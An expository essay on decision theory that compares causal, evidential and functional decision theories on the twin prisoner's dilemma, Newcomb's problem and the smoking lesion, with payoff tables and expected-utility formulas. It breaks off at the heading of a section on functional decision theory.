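# Changing decision theory while values stay fixed: cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma

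## The twin prisoner's dilemma, Newcomb's problem and the parts of an agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. A decision theory is a specific procedure for making that choice. Philosophers have proposed several, and in most everyday cases they all recommend the same act. They disagree when an agent's choice is evidence about something it does not cause. The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, defects against its copy. Agents that follow the main rival theories usually cooperate, though they may want exactly the same things as the agent that defects.

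### The game and its payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other chooses. Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). Any payoffs with the right ordering will do. The ones used here are these, with the agent's own payoff first in each cell:

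| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

With these payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. If both cooperate, each ends up with −1 + 2 = 1. If only one cooperates, that player ends up with −1 and the other with 2. If neither cooperates, both get 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which Bill and Rose each own a cap and prefer the other's. If each player's own cap is worth 1 to them and the other's cap is worth 2, then ending up with both caps is worth 3, swapping is worth 2, not swapping is worth 1, and giving a cap away for nothing is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from each figure gives the table above, and it doesn't affect any choice because it lowers every outcome equally.

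An agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. It gets 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Game theorists therefore say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 0 each, whereas they would get 1 each if both cooperated.

The numbers in the table are utilities. A utility function gives every complete outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. A complete outcome includes what happens to the other player, so the numbers already reflect any kindness or sense of fairness the agent has. Suppose instead that the payoffs were dollars, and that the agent cared about the other player's dollars as much as its own. It would then prefer to give up one dollar so that the other player got two, whatever the other player did. Such an agent would cooperate under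 any of the theories discussed here, and its game would not be a prisoner's dilemma when written in utilities. When the table does hold in utilities, the agent's concern for the other player can't be a further reason to cooperate, because the payoffs already include it.

### Playing against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is a copy of the agent. In the strict version, both players run the same program on the same input, they cannot communicate, and neither choice has any causal effect on the other. Both players know all this, and they play only once, so neither can punish or reward the other later. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the two sit in separate rooms and know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

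If the program is deterministic, both players must make the same choice, so only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible. The case for cooperating is that mutual cooperation is the better of the two. The dominance argument for defecting still applies under these stipulations, because the agent cannot affect what the twin in the other room does, and defecting brings 1 more whichever choice the twin makes.

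Less exact copies raise the same conflict in a weaker form, as long as one player's choice is still good evidence about the other's. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* claims that sharing only the part of the mind that makes the decision is enough to make cooperation rational in a one-shot game. Human twins cooperate with each other more than strangers do, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, but nothing suggests that they do so by reasoning about copies.

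### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is closely related to the twin dilemma but has only one player. The physicist William Newcomb invented it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it, in 1969. Nozick described it again five years later in Gardner's *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices presents two boxes. The first contains $1,000, and the second contains either $1 million or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the second. The being has already put the million in the second box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the person would take both.

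Nozick gives two arguments. The first is that a person who takes both boxes will almost certainly leave with $1,000, because the being will have foreseen it, while a person who takes only the second box will almost certainly leave with a million. The second is that the million is already in the second box or it isn't, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. Taking both boxes dominates when the four possible payoffs are grouped by whether the million is in the box, as in the second argument, but neither act dominates when the same payoffs are grouped by whether the being predicted correctly, as in the first.

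Of the first 148 letters from readers of the column, 89 favoured taking only the second box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the rest thought the problem was impossible or inconsistent in some way, and five recommended cheating. Nozick observed that the two-boxers expected to end up with $1,000 and still thought it best to take both boxes, so they were not trying to outwit the being.

### Lewis's argument that the two problems are one

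In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, the political scientist Steven Brams (1975) called the prisoner's dilemma a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979) went further in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, claiming that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner.

To make the match easier to see, Lewis changes the prizes. Each prisoner may take a transparent box containing $1,000. A prisoner who declines gets nothing for it, but the partner receives $1 million. Each prisoner can therefore take or leave $1,000, and may also receive $1 million. Nothing the prisoner does now affects whether the million comes, and it comes if and only if the partner leaves the other $1,000. Newcomb's problem differs only in the last condition, because there the million comes if and only if the being predicts that the chooser will leave the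 $1,000.

Lewis closes this gap in steps. The prediction can be made before, during or after the choice, as long as the chooser cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided that some process has an outcome that could justify one and the million depends on that outcome. The best process of this kind is simulation, which means putting a replica of the chooser into a replica of the predicament and seeing what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus, and it could be very reliable or rather poor. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, which in this case is the other prisoner. Each prisoner therefore plays the predictor's role in the other's Newcomb problem.

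Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand in Newcomb's problem however reliable the predictor, and for the same reason rational to defect however alike the two prisoners. But the argument is only that a person's answers to the two problems should match, whether that means taking the thousand and defecting or leaving it and cooperating.

The twin prisoner's dilemma matches Newcomb's problem only if the gain from defecting is the same whatever the twin does, because in Newcomb's problem the box with the certain money adds $1,000 whether the other box is full or empty. The payoffs above meet this condition, since 2 − 1 and 0 − (−1) are both 1, but many sets of payoffs with the ordering of a prisoner's dilemma do not.

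Critics have doubted the match on other grounds. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, accepts it for some prisoner's dilemmas and denies it for others. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, considers the prisoner's dilemma closer to a variant he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, and recommends defecting. Two ordinary prisoners may have little reason to treat either one's choice as evidence of the other's, and Lewis allows that the conflict disappears below a certain level of likeness. The match is easier to defend in the twin version, because the set-up specifies that the prisoners are alike.

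### Three parts of an agent

An agent's choice in these problems depends on its utility function, its credences and its decision rule. The utility function here stands for the agent's values. Credences are degrees of belief, each a number between 0 and 1. The decision rule is the procedure that combines utilities and credences, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as a set of rules and methods for taking beliefs and goals and selecting an action. Some philosophers doubt that the three parts can be separated this clearly, but the standard theories treat them as distinct.

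William Riker, a political scientist, suggested in one of the letters Nozick received that one-boxers and two-boxers merely differ in how much they value extra money. Nozick answered in Gardner's column that they need not, which helps to show why the distinction is needed. The usual way to measure how much a person values different sums is to offer them gambles and watch what they choose. Two people can make the same choices among all the ordinary gambles, and so have the same measured utilities for money, yet choose differently in Newcomb's problem. Neal's conditions for the problem rule out differences in values: utility depends only on the amount of money the participant obtains, in proportion to the amount, and participants have no wish to influence later predictions or anyone else's winnings.

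The theories at issue share a general form. Each tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility, and each computes expected utility as a weighted sum:

**expected utility of an act = sum over states of (probability of the state, supposing the act) × (utility of that act in that state)**

A state is a way things might be outside the agent's choice. Here there are two, one in which the twin cooperates and one in which it defects. The utilities come from the agent's values and are the same under every theory. The theories disagree about how to interpret "supposing the act". Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, who says that decision theories differ over the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should evaluate its acts, and are not "competing theories of value".

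Nozick gave a case against the view that supposing an act is just treating it as a piece of news and updating on it. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their mid-thirties and also gives them a scholarly bent. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he takes up baseball because choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the choice of career does not affect who the father is. The example persuaded him that a merely probabilistic link between act and state is not enough to set the dominance argument aside. Those who would take one box, or cooperate with a twin, then have to either explain why their case is different or accept the baseball player's reasoning.

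Two agents can agree on the facts of the twin prisoner's dilemma and still choose differently. Suppose one cooperates with its twin and the other defects. Both are certain that the twin runs the same program, and both would accept the same odds on a bet that the two choices will match. They differ only in what they hold fixed when they ask how well each act would turn out.

### The advantage of cooperating

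For the twin dilemma the general form reduces to one short formula. Let *p* be the probability that the twin cooperates, supposing the agent cooperates, and let *q* be the probability that the twin cooperates, supposing the agent defects. With the payoffs in the table:

- expected utility of cooperating = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1
- expected utility of defecting = *q* × 2 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = 2*q*

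Subtract the second from the first, and write *r* for the difference *p* − *q*:

**advantage of cooperating = −1 + 2*r***

The number *r* is how much more probable the twin's cooperation is, according to the decision theory being used, supposing that the agent cooperates rather than defects. The −1 is what the agent loses for certain by cooperating, and the 2, which is multiplied by *r*, is what the agent gains if the twin cooperates. Cooperating is therefore better when *r* is above one half. For an exact twin, *r* is 0 under causal decision theory and usually at or near 1 under its main rivals. With the same utilities, the advantage of cooperating is then −1 under causal decision theory and usually about +1 under its rivals.

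For anyone who counts the resemblance, inexact twins are an intermediate case. Suppose the agent expects its twin to match its choice with probability 0.8, whichever option it chooses. Then *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.6, and cooperating is ahead by 0.2. If the matching probability is 0.7, *r* falls to 0.4 and defecting is ahead by 0.2.

Newcomb's problem gives a formula of the same form. Let *p* be the probability that the million is in the box if the agent takes only that box, and *q* the probability that it is there if the agent takes both. If utility is proportional to money, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000*p*, taking both has 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, and the advantage of taking one box is −1,000 + 1,000,000*r*. The threshold for *r* is only 0.001, which corresponds to an average reliability, (1 + *r*)/2, of 0.5005. Lewis gives this figure, and many of Nozick's correspondents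 also arrived at it. The theories therefore disagree in Newcomb's problem even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, whereas with the payoffs in the table above, they disagree about the twin case only if the twin matches the agent more than three times in four.

### An early case for cooperating

The best-known informal argument for cooperating comes from a June 1983 magazine column by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as their one move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a lone defector would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. He asked them not to consult anyone and to aim only to make as much money as possible for themselves.

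Hofstadter had hoped for cooperation, but five of the first seven replies he recounts were defections, and one of the two cooperators had tossed a coin. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice, wanting to cooperate but unable to justify it because he thought his choice would not affect the others'. Martin Gardner said that he would defect to maximise his money and cooperate to maximise his satisfactions, and then defected with regret. Gardner's reason for cooperating came from his values, so it does not apply to a player who wants only money.

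Hofstadter meant his argument for exactly that player. If reasoning alone settles the answer, he held, then everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren on opposite sides of a country will both divide 507 by 13 and get 39. So either all rational players choose C or all choose D, and they only have to ask which of those is better for each of them. He called players who see this superrational. In a passage that appears in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, he answered the charge of magical thinking by saying that the argument rests on the universality of reasoning and not on "any mystical kind of causality".

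Superrational players set *r* at 1. Hofstadter gave no method for players who are only partly alike. He worked from examples and, as Demski notes in a short reference entry, never published a full theory. His payoffs would have made a theory harder to state, because defecting gains $2 against a cooperator but $1 against a defector. The equal-gain condition therefore fails, and the advantage of cooperating becomes −1 + 3*r* − *q*. Even with *r* fixed at 0.4, a player should cooperate if *p* and *q* are 0.4 and 0 but defect if they are 1 and 0.6.

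Suppose one of the defectors had read the column afterwards and found it convincing. Given the same letter again, with the same payoffs and the same instruction to get as much money as possible, this person would now answer C. They still aim to get money, and their beliefs about who the other players are and how they think need not have changed. Their behaviour has changed because they use a different rule for getting from aims and beliefs to a choice. This raises the question of whether a change in that rule alone is a change in values.

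## Causal and evidential decision theory on the same payoffs

The general formula for expected utility does not specify what it means to suppose that an agent performs an act. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) define this in the two standard ways.

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains the difference with an example from the Second World War. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, because he never did. If Germany had had them, he would probably have used them and might have won the war. In the first kind of supposition, we add the supposed fact to everything else we believe and adjust the rest to fit. In the second, we keep the world as it was up to the relevant time, change it as little as possible to make room for the supposed fact, and work out what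 would happen from there.

Under EDT, an agent evaluates cooperation by supposing that it does in fact cooperate, in which case a twin running the same program has cooperated too. Under CDT, the agent supposes a change only in what happens in its own room, so the twin in the other room does whatever it was going to do anyway.

### The causal formula

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, begin with the thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. The answers are counterfactuals, statements of the form "if I were to do A, then S would hold". Their version of CDT develops a proposal that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker made to Lewis in a letter of 1972. It weights each outcome by the agent's credence in such a statement:

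**causal expected utility of A = sum over states S of P(if A were done, S would hold) × U(A and S)**

Here P is the agent's credence and U is its utility function. In the twin dilemma, nothing the agent does causally affects the twin's choice in the other room. "If I were to cooperate, the twin would cooperate" and "if I were to defect, the twin would cooperate" are therefore both true exactly when the twin cooperates. Both have the same probability, which is the agent's credence that the twin cooperates.

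This formula has a problem when an act's outcome is a matter of chance. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Perhaps it is neither true that the coin would land heads if you bet nor that it would land tails. Then both counterfactuals have probability 0, so the formula gives the bet an expected utility of 0 and permits it, even though it is sure to lose at least $99.

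Lewis avoided the problem in 1981 by moving the causal information into the states. He used what he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts:

**causal expected utility of A = sum over dependency hypotheses K of P(K) × U(A and K)**

The twin dilemma has two such hypotheses: that the twin cooperates whatever the agent does, and that it defects whatever the agent does. James Joyce's 1999 version of causal decision theory starts from credences in complete possible worlds. To evaluate cooperation, it moves the probability of each world where the agent defects to the nearest worlds where the agent cooperates. If both players defect in the original world, the agent cooperates and the twin still defects in the nearest such world.

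Gallow proves that the three formulas give the same values as long as it is settled what each act would lead to and a few technical conditions hold. They agree about the twin. Let *c* be the agent's credence that the twin cooperates. Then:

- causal expected utility of cooperating = *c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × (−1) = 2*c* − 1
- causal expected utility of defecting = *c* × 2 + (1 − *c*) × 0 = 2*c*

The credence *c* appears in both lines and cancels. The dependence *r* is 0, and cooperating has an advantage of −1.

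An agent following CDT may well change its mind about *c* as it deliberates. Once it leans towards defecting, it should expect its twin to lean the same way, so both expected utilities fall, but the gap between them stays at 1. In some other problems, this kind of updating keeps CDT from reaching a decision. For example, if a man is hiding from Death, and Death has predicted which city he will flee to, each city looks worse to him as soon as he leans towards it. CDT can still reach a decision in the twin prisoner's dilemma because defecting is better at every value of *c*.

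### The dominance argument

The case for defecting can also do without probabilities. It has three premises:

1. The twin's act is not an effect of the agent's act.
2. Whatever the twin does, the agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating.
3. If one act does better than another in every state, and the choice between them has no effect on which state holds, the agent should choose the act that does better.

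It follows that the agent should defect. The first premise is part of the description of the game and the second is arithmetic, but the third is a principle about rational choice.

Dominance reasoning clearly needs some restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and also wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as unrelated to studying. CDT and EDT agree on that, but they restrict dominance reasoning differently. CDT allows it when the states are causally independent of the acts. EDT requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts, which means that learning which act the agent performs would not change the probability of any state. The twin's choice is causally independent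 of the agent's act but not probabilistically independent of it.

Causalists support their version of the restriction by imagining a well-informed friend. In Newcomb's problem, the friend has seen inside the closed box and can signal which choice would leave the chooser richer. The friend will signal to take both boxes whether the closed box is full or empty. The chooser knows this in advance, so it seems odd to act against the advice just because nobody is there to give it. The same argument applies to the twin prisoner's dilemma, where a friend who can see into the twin's room would recommend defecting whatever the twin does.

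EDT can also recommend paying to avoid information. As the textbook chapter points out, someone who follows EDT in Newcomb's problem would pay the predictor £500 not to reveal what is in the closed box. Once they knew, their choice would give them no further evidence about its contents, so they would take both boxes, and people who take both boxes usually find the closed one empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen (2024) shows that only CDT respects the value of information.

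### Twins whose choices cannot differ

Opponents of CDT reply with the strict version of the twin case, in which both players run the same deterministic program on the same input. Even if the two computers are too far apart for any signal to pass between them before both have chosen, neither copy can make the outputs differ, however large the reward for doing so.

Critics of CDT draw two conclusions. First, the dominance argument compares outcomes that cannot happen. The set-up rules out the outcomes described by "if the twin cooperates, I get 2 by defecting" and "if the twin defects, I get −1 by cooperating". Second, CDT compares the acts using the wrong numbers. If the agent's credence that the twin will cooperate is 0.01, CDT gives cooperating an expected utility of −0.98, yet the agent is certain that it will get 1 if it cooperates. The critics think a theory that evaluates an act by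 a figure the agent knows it won't receive no longer reflects what the agent wants.

This casts doubt on the third premise, which assumes that causal independence is enough. It does not refute the first premise, because the copies match through their common origin and neither output causes the other.

Lewis had already considered players who are certain to decide alike, and he thought the certainty changes nothing. In his view, a player who defects is better off than if he had cooperated, since his partner would have made the same choice either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sobel says that with a perfectly reliable predictor, the one-boxer is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes. By the same reasoning, twins who cooperate get 1 each, but either would have got 2 by defecting.

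The dispute is then about how to interpret that "would". The program is deterministic and in fact cooperates, so asking what would have happened if it had defected means supposing something that cannot occur while the program and its input stay the same. We can suppose either that the program itself is different, in which case both outputs change, or that something deviates in one room only, in which case the twin still cooperates. CDT uses the second supposition, because it changes as little of the world as possible and nothing outside the agent's influence. CDT's critics answer that the description of the case excludes exactly this kind of local deviation.

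A causalist can reply that the argument from impossibility rules out too much. A deterministic program with a given input has only one possible output. If the critic strikes out the two cells where the choices differ because they cannot happen, then one of the remaining two must go as well, and the agent has nothing left to choose between. The critic has to say that only the outcomes the agent can rule out while it deliberates should be struck out. The agent already knows that the choices will match, but it doesn't yet know which matching pair it will get. That answer seems reasonable, but it makes the agent's evidence, rather than what its act brings about, the test of which outcomes count, and a causalist has no reason to grant that.

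Uncertainty about which copy it is does not give a CDT agent a reason to cooperate either. Such uncertainty can matter in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor works by simulating the chooser, and that the chooser thinks there is an even chance that it is the simulation and cares only about what the real chooser wins. Taking one box then has a one-half chance of causing the million to be there and a one-half chance of losing $1,000, so CDT favours it by $499,500. But a player in the twin dilemma wants its own payoff, whichever room it is in, and its choice has no effect on what it receives from the other room. It would have a causal reason to cooperate only if it cared about its copy's payoff, which would mean that its utilities were different.

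### The evidential formula

EDT, whose classic statement is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), uses ordinary conditional probability:

**evidential expected utility of A = sum over states S of P(S | A) × U(A and S)**

P(S | A) is the credence that S and A are both true, divided by the credence that A is true. For an exact deterministic twin, the probability that the twin cooperates is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, and the dependence *r* is 1. Cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0, so cooperating has an advantage of +1.

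Gibbard and Harper called the quantity that EDT maximises "value" and the one that CDT maximises "utility". An act has high value if learning that one will perform it would be welcome news, and high utility if it is an effective way to get what one wants. Lewis thought that the evidential theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news", because agents who follow it seek good news about matters they cannot control. Gallow (2020) puts the orthodox causal view more gently in *The causal decision theorist’s guide to managing the news*, saying that an act can inform the agent about things outside the agent's control, but that the agent should set that information aside when choosing.

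Supporters of EDT have arguments besides the complaint that two-boxers and defectors end up poorer. Conditional probability has an exact definition, whereas philosophers still disagree about what causation is, and Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy. EDT also fits Jeffrey's account of desirability, on which the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is given the proposition. An act's evidential expected utility is then how desirable it is that the agent performs the act, so causalists must accept that a rational agent will sometimes pick the less desirable of two acts.

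The evidential formula also gives the same values however one divides up the states. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is right 95% of the time for either choice, EDT values one box at $950,000 and two boxes at $51,000, whether one groups the outcomes by what is in the box or by whether the prediction was right. Lewis's formula is reliable only when the states are dependency hypotheses, so a causalist has to choose the grouping carefully.

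EDT relies on P(S | A), which is undefined when the agent gives A a probability of 0, because the definition then divides by 0. A twin certain that it will defect therefore can't work out what cooperating would indicate. EDT needs an agent that gives both acts a nonzero probability while it deliberates. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its own acts, in which case EDT could not evaluate any act. Joyce answered that such probabilities are legitimate and added that CDT can do without them.

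### How alike the twins must be

With an imperfect twin, *r* is between 0 and 1 for EDT and still 0 for CDT. If cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by *k* and the twin's cooperation raises it by *b*, the advantage of cooperating is −*k* + *br*, so EDT recommends cooperating when *r* is greater than *k*/*b*. In the table used here, *k* is 1 and *b* is 2, so the threshold is one half. If the twin is equally likely to match either choice, this corresponds to matching three times in four.

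Newcomb's problem breaks even at 50.05% because its stakes are more lopsided, not because predictors are better evidence than twins. Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma has the same stakes and the same break-even point. Whether EDT would cooperate in a real case therefore depends on both the ratio of the stakes and how alike the players are.

The matching rate can mislead when it differs between the two acts. Suppose the twin cooperates with probability 0.95 if the agent cooperates and 0.5 if the agent defects. The twin nearly always matches a cooperator, but *r* is only 0.45. Defecting has an expected payoff 0.1 higher than cooperating, because the twin still cooperates half the time when the agent defects.

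The threshold also changes when the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does. In the textbook chapter's version, the prisoners care only about their own sentences. Each gets 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 8 years. If the partner makes the same choice with probability 0.8, the expected sentence under EDT is 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for staying silent, so EDT recommends silence. The break-even matching rate is two thirds. CDT recommends confessing whatever the matching rate, although the expected saving from confessing now ranges from 1 to 3 years, depending on how likely the agent thinks the partner is to confess.

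### Copies that choose at random

Even an exact copy can fall below the threshold. Lewis mentions in a footnote that the conflict may vanish if both players are likely to choose at random, and simple probability theory shows the extent of this effect.

Suppose two copies each cooperate with the same probability *t*, and each makes its own random draw. Two copies of a language model do this when they sample their answers separately from the same probabilities. If a copy doesn't know *t*, its own choice is evidence about *t*, and so about its twin's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss doesn't influence the second.

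Let *μ* be the average value of *t* according to the agent's credences, and *v* its variance, which measures how spread out those credences are. For any given *t*, both copies cooperate with probability *t*². Averaging over *t* gives *μ*² + *v*. Dividing by the probability that the agent cooperates, which is *μ*, gives the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent does. The same steps give the figure for a defecting agent:

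- P(twin cooperates | agent cooperates) = (*μ*² + *v*)/*μ* = *μ* + *v*/*μ*
- P(twin cooperates | agent defects) = (*μ* − *μ*² − *v*)/(1 − *μ*) = *μ* − *v*/(1 − *μ*)

Subtracting the second from the first:

***r* = *v* / (*μ*(1 − *μ*))**

The denominator is the variance of a single choice, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. So *r* is the share of the uncertainty about that choice that comes from not knowing the rate, and the remainder is sheer chance. With the payoffs in the table, EDT cooperates only if more than half of the uncertainty is about the rate. The following cases all have an average rate of one half:

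| What the agent believes about the rate | Variance | *r* | Advantage of cooperating under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 1/12 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2), which favours rates near 0 and 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 |
| It is either 0 or 1, with equal probability | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |

The last row is the deterministic twin case again. The agent knows it always makes the same choice, but not which one, so it treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of the twin's. In the first row, the agent knows its cooperation rate exactly, so it learns nothing new about the twin from its own choice, and EDT defects against a perfect copy just as CDT does.

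Evidence about its own habits moves the agent towards the first row. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, a standard prior for an unknown rate, gives *r* = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). Each past choice the agent observes adds 1 to *a* + *b*, so after a single observation *r* is below one half, whatever the values of *a* and *b*. So if both copies have seen how the program chose in one earlier trial of the same situation, and the rate hasn't changed since, EDT recommends defecting whatever Beta prior they started with.

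The calculation assumes that the choice is still a random draw after the agent has finished reasoning. That may be wrong for an agent that reliably does whatever its reasoning recommends. If the reasoning determines the choice in one room, it determines the same choice in the other, and *r* rises back towards 1. Whether the choice is random or determined by the reasoning depends on how the agent works, which can't be inferred from the fact that the other player is an exact copy.

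### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The standard objection to EDT also stems from the fact that it treats a choice as evidence. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smokers had far higher cancer rates because a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. In the usual hypothetical version, known as the smoking lesion, a lesion inclines people to smoke and also tends to give them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm.

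The textbook chapter gives the example of a person who mildly enjoys smoking. Smoking is worth 1 without cancer and −9 with it, and not smoking is worth 0 without cancer and −10 with it. The person's credence in getting cancer is 0.8 if they smoke and 0.2 if they don't. EDT gives smoking −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7 and abstaining −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2, so it recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking because it adds 1 whether or not the person will get cancer.

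Most people who consider the smoking lesion case side with CDT. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses it as a running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial, unlike Newcomb's problem. Statisticians would call this confounding, in which a common cause produces a correlation between two things that may not affect each other. In Sjölander's models, an equation determines each variable from its causes. EDT averages utility over the agents who in fact smoke. CDT deletes the equation that determines smoking, sets smoking to "yes", and leaves the lesion as it was.

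The objection bears directly on the twins, because the two problems have the same arithmetic. Let *r* be how much more probable it is that the person stays free of cancer given that they abstain than given that they smoke. Abstaining has an advantage of −1 + 10*r*, which is 5 here because *r* is 0.6. Both abstaining and cooperating give up a certain benefit of 1 in exchange for good news about something the act doesn't cause. If it is foolish to abstain, the causalist can ask why it isn't foolish to cooperate. Nozick's baseball player, who avoids a scholarly career because of a gene he either has or lacks, raises the same difficulty.

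Defenders of EDT reply that their theory would recommend smoking. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a desire to, and someone deciding whether to smoke can notice that desire. The desire is evidence that they will get cancer, but acting on it adds no further evidence. Suppose that people who feel the desire get cancer with probability 0.8, whether they smoke or not. For such a person *r* is 0, smoking is worth −7 and abstaining is worth −8, so EDT recommends smoking. This argument is called the tickle defence, after the noticeable "tickle" of desire. Philosophers say that the desire screens off the act from the disease, meaning that once the desire is known, the act makes no further difference to the probability of disease.

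Even in the smoking case, the reply assumes that agents know their own beliefs and desires and act on them. Lewis and others objected that a theory of rational choice should also guide agents who lack that self-knowledge. Sobel added that even when EDT gives the right recommendation this way, it does so for the wrong reason.

The defence is a problem for anyone who favours EDT on the grounds that it cooperates in the twin dilemma. Ellery Eells, who developed the defence in the early 1980s, thought it also applied to Newcomb's problem. On his account, the chooser's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, and the chooser knows what they are, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. If the same held for twins, EDT would defect and would no longer disagree with CDT.

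Whether it does hold depends on what the twins have in common. Two people might be alike only in temperament, so that both feel a pull towards cooperating. Once each has noticed the pull, neither one's final choice gives any further evidence about the other's, so *r* falls to 0 and EDT defects. The same happens with a copy that chooses at random at a known rate, because once the rate is known, the agent's own choice gives no further evidence about the copy's.

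A deterministic twin shares the agent's program as well as its desires. The agent knows its utilities, which are in the table, and its credences about the game, but it doesn't yet know what choice its reasoning will produce from them. Paul Horwich raised this kind of objection to Eells: an agent may know that its choice results from its beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce it. Here the agent lacks the program's output, which it can learn only by finishing its deliberation, and by then it has chosen. Nothing it can notice beforehand screens off its choice from the twin's, so *r* stays at 1 and EDT cooperates.

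Eells tried to close the gap with a dynamic version of the defence, in which the agent tracks its inclinations as it deliberates and takes them into account. Suppose it notices halfway through that it is leaning towards cooperation, which means its twin is too. If the remaining steps are independent noise, the lean screens off the agent's final choice from its twin's, and EDT defects. If the remaining steps continue the same deterministic computation, the two choices are still correlated. Huttegger (2023) worked out a reconciliation of this sort for Newcomb's problem and found that it can fail when the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. A deterministic twin's choice reflects every step the agent has yet to take, even if the twin knows nothing about the agent.

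So EDT can recommend both smoking in the ordinary lesion case and cooperating with a deterministic twin. But a lesion might affect the reasoning itself, so that people who have it tend to conclude "smoke" through steps they can't observe in advance. The tickle defence would not cover that case either, and EDT would recommend abstaining, even though smoking would still do no harm. Someone who wants to smoke in that case and also cooperate with the twin needs a theory that distinguishes a shared computation from a shared cause.

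## Functional and updateless decision theories

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision rule as a mathematical function and its decision as that function's output. It chooses the output that would have the best results, taking into account everywhere the function is computed. If a twin in another room computes the same function, the agent counts the twin's act among those results.

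### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed FDT, compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both add 6288 and 1048 and show 7336. The calculators may differ in design, and neither display affects the other. But anyone who sees one display can be fairly sure of the other, because both machines compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviours "subjunctively depend" on it.

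Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her note would have been different had the calculator shown something else. Correlation alone is not enough. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had she bought a green one.

A predictor with an accurate model of the agent in effect computes the agent's function, much as a twin does. A lesion that causes cancer may influence how a person reasons, and Yudkowsky and Soares model it as determining which of two functions the person runs, but it doesn't compute either function's output and cause cancer accordingly. FDT therefore recommends smoking even if the lesion affects the reasoning itself, and it still recommends cooperating with the twin.

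### Setting the output of the function

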